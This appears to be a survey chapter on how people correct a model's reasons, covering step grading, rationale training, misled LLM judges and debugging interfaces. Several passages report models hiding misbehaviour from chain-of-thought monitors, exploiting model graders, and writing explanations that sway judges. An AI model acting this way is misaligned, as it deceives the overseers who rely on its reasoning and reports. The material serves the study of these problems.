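A successful edit doesn't show that the original step was the model's reason, because the new step is in the prompt and can influence the answer even if the old one didn't. Suppose a model labels a review "negative" because the site's star rating appears in the text, but writes that the critic disliked the plot. A person edits the sentence about the plot, and the label changes to "positive". The star rating would still decide the next review's label, because the person never objected to it and the model's weights haven't changed.

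### Grading the steps as well as the answer

To change how a model handles the next question, developers have to train it. The simplest way to train a model to reason is to reward it when the final answer is right. Suppose a problem asks how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 4 pens. A model might write "4 + 6 = 10, and 10 × 2 = 20". The answer is correct, so this solution gets the same reward as "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 4 = 20". The reward makes the model more likely to repeat the faulty reasoning too, just as confirming the label "wolf" strengthened the classifier's reliance on snow.

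Step-by-step grading, also called process supervision, marks each step of a solution. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with final-answer grading on GSM8K. Both gave similar rates of wrong answers, and final-answer grading needed much less labelling, but the two differed in how often a right answer came with faulty reasoning. Their best system reduced the share of right-answer solutions with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier method.

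A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People judged about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder maths problems, and the researchers trained a grader on these judgements to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution, so one bad step lowers the score even if the final answer is right. Steps rated 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give a score of 0.16, whereas three steps rated 0.9 give 0.73. When the grader chose the best of many attempts at each test problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers.

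Step grading did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. The AI company DeepSeek listed it among its unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 report on R1, a model that learned to reason mainly through rewards. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step and to judge automatically whether a step is right. It also warned that a model in training learns to exploit a grader that is itself a model. Researchers are still trying to improve graders. In 2025, for instance, Khalifa and colleagues proposed graders that write out their own reasoning before they score a step.

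Mathematics is also a favourable case, because if every step is valid, the answer follows, and it matters less how the model arrived at the steps. In most classification, a stated reason can be true without settling the label or having influenced it. For example, a model's remark that a critic disliked the plot may be correct, but the review could still be positive, and the model may have chosen its label for other reasons.

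### Training on written rationales

Developers can also train a model on examples of good reasoning. Each example contains an input, a rationale and a label, and the model learns to write the rationale and label when given the input. The rationales may come from people or, more cheaply, from a larger model.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method on four models that take both images and text. The models had to decide whether a picture would persuade people of a message, such as "make coffee at home". Before training, the models' written reasoning often named something in the picture related to the message and treated its presence as proof that the picture was persuasive. For the coffee message, one model cited the coffee machine and answered "yes", although people had found the picture unpersuasive.

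For each training picture, a larger model received the correct label and wrote several rationales for it. Some had to mention evidence against the label, and others had to focus on details rather than the whole scene. The researchers trained each of the four models on about 5,700 of these rationales. They then had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the rationales behind "yes" answers and count how many used the shortcut. Its judgments matched people's 90% of the time.

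The researchers also tested whether the answers depended on the evidence cited in the rationale. They used a program to weaken that evidence in the picture, and recorded whether the model became less confident in its original label.

| Model | Shortcut in "yes" rationales, before | After | Less confident when cited evidence is weakened, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 64.6% | 25.7% | 75.4% | 66.5% |
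| Qwen | 20.5% | 12.6% | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA | 13.9% | 11.4% | 79.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma | 1.8% | 4.4% | 63.4% | 69.3% |

The shortcut became less common in three models, and their rationales improved, but their answers came to depend less on the evidence that the rationales cited. In Gemma, which had hardly used the shortcut before, it became more common and the answers came to depend more on the cited evidence. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is worrying. An edit unrelated to the rationale lowers confidence about half the time (53.5% in a check on the larger models), so LLaVA's 57.2% indicates almost no dependence on the cited evidence.

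The count of shortcuts also has a weakness, because GPT-6 Astra judged only the models' written reasons, which may differ from what the models relied on. A model that still answered "yes" to every coffee machine, but had learned to add that the machine looks inviting, would be counted as having stopped using the shortcut. Training on labels alone gave about the same accuracy as training on rationales, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the models stopped relying on shortcuts either. Dembinsky and colleagues had the same problem with image classifiers, whose attribution maps improved much more than their behaviour.

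Other measures did improve. The share of rationales that matched what was in the picture rose from 61.5% to 79.3% on average, and nearly all rationales now supported the label that followed them. The share of cases with a right label but a rationale that misdescribed the picture or didn't support the label fell from about 23% to about 15%. However, wrong labels also came with better rationales. Depending on the model, 74% to 81% of the remaining mistakes had a rationale that fitted the picture and supported the label, compared with 40% to 65% before. After training, a reviewer would have found it harder to catch mistakes by reading the rationales.

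Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for the correct label alone. In one set of results, 31 rationales described the picture wrongly, but 27 of these still led to the correct label. A reward based only on the label could not distinguish those 27 from sound rationales.

### How a plausible explanation misleads an automated judge

People can't read millions of rationales, so developers increasingly use language models as judges, both to test other models and to train them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how explanations affect such judges. They used 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a proposed answer. Of these answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Fourteen models judged each answer against the picture, first without an explanation and then with only a supporting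 explanation added.

Two rates describe the results. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and should be high. The incorrect rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, and should be low.

| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
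| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they were given an explanation. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the extra right answers nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. Tracking accuracy alone would therefore have missed the change.

To separate a judge's skill from its leniency, Cai and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. Let *z* be the function that converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. Write *C* for the correct rejection rate and *I* for the incorrect rejection rate. Then

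*d′* = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*I*)

*c* = ½ [*z*(*C*) + *z*(*I*)]

The discriminability *d′* measures how well the judge tells wrong answers from right ones, and is zero if the judge rejects both equally often. The decision criterion *c* measures how strict the judge is, and falls when the judge accepts more answers of either kind. Calculated from the averages in the table, *d′* is 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain one, while *c* drops from −0.46 to −0.84. With the explanation, the judges were more lenient and no better at telling which answers were wrong. The researchers calculated both measures for each judge and found a similar shift in *c* and no clear change in *d′*.

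The controls help explain why. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, so the judges were responding to the text's support for the answer. Arguments written to be persuasive, using 41 different techniques, worked no better than plain explanations. Persuasive arguments still misled some judges on a set of easy questions that the judges could answer themselves 93% of the time, lowering the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

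Two of the fourteen judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the opposite effect and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Telling a judge to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average but did little or nothing for some models. Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and a stronger judge might be harder to sway.

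Judges in the study assessed only the answer, so the results don't show whether they can spot a bad reason behind a right answer. The study does suggest what could go wrong if they tried. The model that wrote the explanations had no incentive to fool the judge. In training, explanations that won over the judge would earn more reward, so the model would learn to write more like them.

### The dispute over training on stated reasons

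Some researchers think that training on stated reasons teaches a model to reason soundly. Correcting a wrong step gives the model more information than marking only the answer, and the 2022 study reduced faulty reasoning behind right answers. Young cites work by Wang and colleagues in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what a model wrote and how it reached its answer. The argument is strongest where a grader can check the steps independently, as in mathematics or runnable code.

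Others think feedback on written reasons teaches a model to write reasoning that looks sound. The grader sees only the text, and better text may be easier to learn than a better way of deciding. In experiments, when developers penalised models for writing about misbehaviour, the models learned to leave it out but often kept misbehaving. The rationales in the persuasion study weren't written to hide anything, but they also improved without the answers depending more on them.

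Some people treat a language model's written reasoning as its working, so they see a bad step as a fault to fix. Others treat it as evidence about what the model is doing, and for them a correction may destroy the evidence and leave the fault in place. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't fully describe the computation, which is a reason to avoid damaging it.

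OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A model trained this way gets no extra reward for making its chain of thought look better, but the text still may not be faithful. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding answers alone improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

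Leaving the chain of thought ungraded also makes it harder to correct a bad reason. If a model reaches the right label through a bad step, a grader that checks only the answer will still reward it. Developers could grade the shorter explanation that users see and leave the chain of thought ungraded as a check on it. People could then correct the explanation without directly training the text that monitors rely on, but this might still change the chain of thought, since the same weights produce both.

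## Interfaces for rejecting a reason

A person can make only the objections that an interface accepts. CAIPI accepts a list of parts of the input that shouldn't matter, but in most of the usable comments that Ghai and colleagues collected, people asked for something else. Other systems accept a new word, a different weight or a written rule, and their designers have tested them with people.

### Seven principles of explanatory debugging

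In explanatory debugging, a system explains each prediction and the person corrects the model by changing the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, set out seven principles for this and built them into EluciDebug, their email sorter. Three of them cover what the system shows:

- Be sound. Everything in the explanation should be true of the model, so it shouldn't describe a neural network as if it were a decision tree.
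- Be complete. The explanation should leave out nothing that the model uses.
- Don't overwhelm. People should be able to take the explanation in.

The other four cover what the person can do:

- Be actionable. The person should correct the explanation itself, not fill in a separate form.
- Be reversible. Corrections can make a model worse, so people need an easy way to take them back.
- Always honour feedback. An earlier study of learning thermostats found that people stop correcting a system that seems to ignore them.
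- Show incremental changes. One correction may not change any label, so the display should also report small shifts in the model's confidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a sound explanation "faithful". It is hard to make an explanation complete without overwhelming people, because nobody can read through 10,000 features. Kulesza and colleagues therefore simplified the model instead of the explanation. Their EluciDebug starts with only ten words, and in their tests it was no more accurate with 50.

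### What an EluciDebug user can change

EluciDebug looks like an email program. In the study, it used a naive Bayes classifier to sort messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. The classifier estimates how often each word occurs in each folder, multiplies the estimates for the words in a new message, and gives extra weight to the folder that already holds more messages.

When the person selects a message, a word cloud shows the words that affected its classification. Each word's colour indicates which folder it supports, and its size indicates how strongly. A bar chart compares the sizes of the folders, and a final line combines the evidence from the words and the folder sizes into a confidence.

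A separate panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. The person can add a word, delete one, or drag a bar up or down. Dragging a bar changes *p* in the classifier's formula for the probability of a word in a folder:

(*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages. *p* is a starting count, normally 1, so that a word missing from the folder doesn't get a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words in use.

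Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in each folder. "Goalie" occurs 4 times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is 5/50, or 0.10, for hockey and 1/50, or 0.02, for baseball, so it counts five to one for hockey. If the person drags the hockey bar up until *p* is 6, the hockey probability becomes 10/55, or 0.18, and the word counts about nine to one for hockey.

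This correction could fade as the person labels more messages. With ten times as many occurrences in the hockey folder, a *p* of 6 would give a probability of only 0.11. EluciDebug therefore raises the starting counts in proportion to the real ones, which keeps the probability at 0.18.

As the person types a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it. After each change, arrows mark every rise or fall in the classifier's confidence, and a grey background marks messages that have changed folder. An undo button can reverse any number of changes.

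Deleting a word removes it from the classifier, not just from the display. However, the person can't edit the word cloud, so if a hockey message is in the right folder because of a name in someone's signature, they have to find that name in the other panel and delete it there.

### The study of 77 people

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken no more than an introductory programming course. The program started with ten labelled newsgroup posts, five about each sport, and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full system, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label posts. Both groups had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The table gives averages.

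| | Labels only | Explanations and word corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Messages viewed | 296 | 151 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | – | 34.5 |
| Words removed | – | 8.2 |
| Word weights adjusted | – | 18.3 |
| F1 of the classifier they worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 of a classifier that used every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

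The group with explanations built a better classifier than the other group, using about 108 actions to the other group's 182. Each action raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.16 for the other group.

The labels-only group did better in the second F1 comparison, which the researchers calculated afterwards. They trained a classifier on every word in the messages each person had labelled and ignored the word corrections, so the comparison is between 182 labels and 47. It shows that labelling can be the better use of half an hour when messages are quick to label, but not whether word corrections would help a classifier with a full vocabulary. The word tools also seem to have drawn people away from labelling, since three participants with the tools labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

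To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants how a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages, and why. Most of the difference between the groups came from words that affected the classifier but had nothing to do with the topic. The group with explanations scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the other group scored 2.8. A person needs to notice such accidental cues to reject a bad reason. But the group with explanations could also see a list of the classifier's words during the test, so the comparison partly measures whether they could read that list. Neither group understood the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), although the explanations had shown it for every message.

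The two groups reported similar workloads. The study didn't count how often people corrected a word that the classifier had used to sort a message correctly, so it can't show whether they noticed bad reasons behind correct labels.

### Correcting a language model's instructions

A language model doesn't have a short list of word weights to drag. People usually adjust it by editing its prompt, the written instructions it receives with every input. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built an interface that turns objections into changes to the prompt. One of their examples is a bank's chatbot that refuses a question about credit scores because the customer also mentions applying for jobs. The person works through five steps:

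1. The program generates inputs that the current prompt is likely to handle badly. The person marks the model's outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect".
2. After "Incorrect", the person states what went wrong, for instance that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores whatever else the customer mentions. They can write this themselves or choose one of two suggestions from a language model.
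3. The program generates three similar inputs, and the person checks whether the same fault occurs.
4. The program proposes a change to the prompt, which the person can accept, edit or reject.
5. The program runs the new prompt on every case collected so far and shows the old and new outputs side by side. A language model guesses whether each new output is right, based on the person's earlier labels, and the person can overrule it.

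Lee and Kahng first tested this with programs that acted as content moderators with fixed rules. One round raised accuracy on real comments from 40% to 50%. Without the stated reason and the similar cases, accuracy reached only 43%. They removed both steps together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Accuracy levelled off at about 59% after eight rounds.

They then asked 16 university students to write moderation rules for two websites, using the full system for one and a plain prompt editor for the other. The students had up to ten minutes for each. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments per site, and the researchers compared the model's answers with those labels. The average F1 was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the plain editor. Students using the full system collected more test cases (an average of 14.2 versus 7.9), and a larger share of those cases exposed a fault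 (52% versus 27%). With the plain editor, four students ended up with a prompt that didn't change any answers on the 20 comments.

The plain editor lacked several features at once, so the study can't show which ones mattered. The students also labelled the comments after using each system, so using it may have changed the standards they labelled by as well as their prompts.

### Correcting the standard behind a score

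Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, let people edit the criteria a language model uses to judge writing. The task is scoring and not classification, but a person who changes a criterion is correcting the grounds for the model's verdict. The criteria form a rubric, a table with one row per criterion and one column per level of quality. The model picks a level *s* for each criterion, and the program combines these using the weights *w* that the person has set:

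score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / *L*

Here *L* is the number of levels, and the weights add up to 100. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the score is 56.

The person can click on a level to read why the model chose it or why it didn't choose a higher one, and can ask for a revision that would reach the higher level. If the person disagrees with the reasoning, they change the rubric. One participant noticed that the "Organization" criterion also led the model to edit grammar, and decided to restrict it to structure. The model can also score the rubric, for example on whether its levels are clearly distinct.

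In one experiment, 36 people designed rubrics with one of three kinds of feedback: a general written comment, scores on a fixed rubric, or the full system with its explanations. The final rubrics scored 78.4, 79.7 and 86.3 out of 100, respectively. Participants rated the feedback's helpfulness at 1.7, 1.1 and 2.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, so scores without explanations were rated lowest. The full system didn't significantly increase people's sense of control.

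The rubric scores need some caution because the same model gave the feedback and marked the final rubrics, using the same criteria. The full system may therefore have helped people meet the model's criteria more than it helped them express what they wanted. Bai and colleagues found that the model's total scores agreed closely with those of two experienced English tutors, but the tutors marked essays, not rubrics. Those essays came from an experiment in which 48 people revised texts. The full system produced the largest gains in that experiment, though its lead over the fixed rubric was significant under only one of two scoring methods.

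The model's explanation for a level may also be unfaithful, in which case a person could rewrite a criterion that had little to do with the score.

### Asking about the label and the reason separately

In Lee and Kahng's interface, an output that is right for the wrong reason is marked "Correct", and the program doesn't prompt for a reason. EluciDebug lets people change words at any time, but it doesn't prompt them to judge the explanation of a correctly sorted message. People look less closely when they agree with a label, so an interface that relies on them to report bad reasons unprompted will probably miss most of these cases.

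In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) recruited people who knew football and showed them predictions of the chance that a shot would score. Arrows showed which features, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position, raised or lowered that chance. Participants rated their agreement with the prediction and with the explanation separately, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

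A scale lets people record partial agreement. One of the students writing moderation rules struggled with borderline posts because "Correct" and "Incorrect" were the only choices. The four reply tags of the PXP protocol have the same limit.

### What the person may say

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies in which people or simulated users corrected text models with the help of explanations. Six studies collected judgments about which words were relevant, and six collected corrected labels. Only one asked people how they would reason about the case. In that study's hate-speech example, a person could say that if "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, both words and their combination should count for more. Such a correction is far more precise than a list of words, but it takes more expertise to write.

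EluciDebug gives the best measure of what people do when they can add and adjust words as well as remove them. The average participant made 61 changes to the word list, of which about 8 were removals and the rest were additions and adjustments. These averages probably overstate how often people want to add words, because the classifier started with only ten and had obvious gaps.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that people without training are poor at correcting the numerical weights that set how much each feature counts. Dragging a bar instead avoids the numbers, but people still have to judge how high the bar should be.

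To reject part of a chain of thought, a person needs to be able to point to a wrong step, as Vis-CoT allows. Written rules can express almost anything, but people may not know how to phrase them. One of the moderation students found it hard to put a reason into words and welcomed the suggested ones. However, a person in a hurry may pick a suggestion that is only roughly right, and the program would then record the language model's guess as the person's objection.

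### One case or every case

Changes made in EluciDebug, or to a prompt or rubric, apply to all messages, which saves work. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Ribeiro and his co-authors in which online workers looked at explanations for only ten newsgroup posts and picked out words that shouldn't count. The researchers deleted these words from the whole training set and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds.

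Corrections that each fix the case in front of the person can together make the model worse overall, a danger the survey calls local decision pitfalls. A moderator who deletes a word because of one comment may not think of the comments in which that word was good evidence.

Lee and Kahng generate three similar cases to test whether a correction generalises, but they instruct the language model to reproduce the fault "without widening scope". The cases therefore show whether the fault is common, not whether the new rule is too broad. An overly broad rule is caught only if the collected test cases happen to include a counterexample. Generating a few cases in which the rule should not apply would test for this directly.

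### Showing the effect before the person accepts it

An interface can show the effect of a correction before applying it, or apply the correction and let the person undo it. EluciDebug mostly does the second. Its classifier recalculates immediately, so people can see the result of each change and undo it. The prompt system does some of both. The person tests the fault on three cases before accepting a new line, then sees the effect on the collected cases and can return to an earlier version.

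The evidence for either design is indirect. Students liked comparing old and new outputs side by side, but neither study tested the system with and without that feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing improvements after each update because people expect their feedback to have an effect.

Slow processing limits what an interface can show. Running a new prompt on 50 cases took 53 seconds when the program sent them one at a time and under 6 seconds when it sent ten at once. Retraining a neural network takes longer, so a person may have to wait or judge from an estimate.

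The side-by-side display can also mislead, because a language model fills in most of the verdicts on the new outputs. One student worried that some users would stop thinking for themselves and accept the model's verdicts.

### Which cases to show

No one can review every explanation, so someone has to choose which ones to show. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, some researchers show only wrong predictions, which leaves out every case with a right label and a bad reason. Others use active learning, as CAIPI does, and favour predictions with uncertain labels. But a model that relies on a shortcut can be very confident, so this method may miss bad reasons.

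Stradiotti and colleagues tested this with the football ratings, for which 175 people each judged 30 predictions, giving five ratings for each of 1,050 shots. They measured how well several scores separated good explanations from poor ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's confidence in its prediction got 0.46 and a measure of how familiar the input was got 0.39, so both did worse than guessing.

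In one simulated test, which distinguished sleep from waking in brain recordings, confidence scored 0.24. More confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A program that asked people about its least certain cases would mostly have shown them explanations that needed no correction.

### Withholding an explanation that is too poor

Learning to reject is an established technique in which a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong and passes the case to a person. Stradiotti and colleagues extended it with a method called REX, which also declines when the explanation is likely to be poor. REX trains a second classifier on explanations that people have rated. The classifier's inputs are the explanation's attribution scores and automatic estimates of whether the explanation is faithful and whether repeated explanations of the same prediction agree.

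The second classifier gives each explanation a quality score φ. If φ is below a threshold τ, the system shows neither the label nor the explanation, and the person decides the case unaided. A higher τ leaves more cases to people, so the developer can set it to match the number they have time for.

Participants could also flag features whose scores looked wrong, and REX uses these flags to make extra training examples. In a copy of an explanation that people rated as good, it slightly changes the scores they flagged. In a copy of one they rated as poor, it changes the scores they didn't flag. Neither change should affect the overall rating, so each copy keeps the rating of the original.

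On the football data, REX separated good explanations from poor ones with a score of 0.64, better than all four alternatives, but the margin was too small to rely on. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the researchers removed explanations on which the raters disagreed.

The ratings measure whether people find an explanation plausible. A faithful map that highlights snow would get a low rating, so a rejector trained on these ratings would learn to withhold such maps. That protects the person from a label based on a bad reason, but it also hides the evidence that the model needs correcting. The withheld cases should go to someone who can change the model. Stradiotti and colleagues plan to study how such ratings could help correct models that rely on shortcuts.

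### Showing a quality score beside the explanation

A system can also show a score with every explanation to warn people about weak ones. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believing without Seeing*, using models that answer questions about pictures. The participants couldn't see the pictures, just as a blind user couldn't.

One of their two scores, Visual Fidelity, measures how accurately the explanation describes the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, a second model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. An explanation that describes the picture correctly may still not reflect the classifier's actual reasons.

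The other score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. The program removes the answers from the explanation and estimates how strongly the rest implies each answer. The score is the chosen answer's share of the total. In one example, a model outputs "noon" as the time shown in a photo, with an explanation that mentions a clock and some shadows. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. The score is 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Visual Fidelity is 0.50 because some of the details weren't in the picture, and the product of the two scores is 0.29.

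Participants judged whether the model's answers were right. On one set of questions, those who saw the product of the two scores judged correctly 11.1 percentage points more often than those who saw only the explanation, and they accepted wrong answers 15.4 points less often. These figures exclude cases where participants said they were unsure. The researchers also showed some people random scores as a control, and the real scores did better.

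When He and colleagues showed the same number under a different name, such as a general "AI confidence", the results barely changed. People seem to have read the score as a sign of whether the answer was right, which was what they had to judge. In a dialogue about reasons, a low score on a right answer with a bad explanation might therefore lead the person to reject the answer as well.

Showing people which details had failed the check, instead of a number, improved their judgments for Visual Fidelity but worsened them for Contrastiveness. A list of failed details also helps with correction because it gives people something specific to reject.

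### How much effort to ask for

People who used explanatory debugging didn't find it more work than labelling, but they were sorting posts about two familiar sports. Bai's group also had six people write a rubric, apply it to a text and revise it. One said judging the rubric and the essay at the same time "felt like my brain was splitting in two". Another found it tiring to switch between the roles of teacher and editor.

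Making detailed feedback optional reduces the burden, but some people will skip it. In the football study, flagging individual features was optional, and the researchers excluded participants who never flagged one, but in real use those people's opinions would still count.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues in which the version that frustrated people most showed them explanations but gave them no way to respond. They suggest collecting corrections from developers or subject experts where possible, since a poor explanation can damage an ordinary user's trust.

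Effort also grows as corrections accumulate. One student pointed out that the set of test cases keeps expanding and wanted to hide the cases whose outputs hadn't changed.

### A constructed dialogue

In this invented example, a moderator reviews the decisions of a program that labels comments "abusive" or "not abusive". The program adds up the weights of the features it finds in a comment and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. The sum starts at −2, and the program adds 3 if the comment names an ethnic group and 1 if it contains the word "vermin".

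1. The program shows the comment "The Turkish family upstairs are vermin". It gives the label "abusive", with a probability of 0.88, and highlights "Turkish" as the main reason. The moderator marks the label right and the explanation wrong.
2. The program asks what is wrong with the explanation. The moderator selects "Turkish" and chooses "this shouldn't matter".
3. The program asks whether this applies to the one comment, to the word "Turkish" everywhere, or to the name of any ethnic group. The moderator chooses the last.
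4. The program tries the correction on a copy of the model and lists the labels that would change. "The Turkish family upstairs are lovely", which it had wrongly called abusive, would become "not abusive". But so would the original comment, because "vermin" alone gives a probability of only 0.27.
5. The moderator adds that "vermin" should have been enough, and the program raises its weight to 4. The new preview puts the original comment back at 0.88. It also shows that "Send every Turkish family home" would lose its correct label.
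6. The moderator sees that the group's name does matter in that comment, because it identifies the people the writer wants to expel. They add a rule that a demand to expel people is abusive when it targets an ethnic group. The program gives this combination a weight of 4, the preview shows no more bad changes, and the moderator accepts all three corrections.

The program can set these weights directly. With a neural network, it would have to retrain before it could show a preview. Either way, the last step is to compare the old and new models on altered comments:

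| Comment | Correct label | Probability of "abusive" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Turkish family upstairs are vermin | Abusive | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The family upstairs are vermin | Abusive | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| The Turkish family upstairs are lovely | Not abusive | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| The family upstairs are lovely | Not abusive | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The Turkish family upstairs are parasites | Abusive | 0.73 | 0.12 |

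Removing "Turkish" used to change the label in both pairs but no longer does, so the correction has changed the model as well as its explanation.

After the correction, the model gets the comment in the last row wrong. The old model got it right only because the comment named an ethnic group, and had never learned that "parasites" is an insult. The moderator could add that word by hand, but the program would still miss other insults, so it also needs more labelled comments that contain a variety of them.
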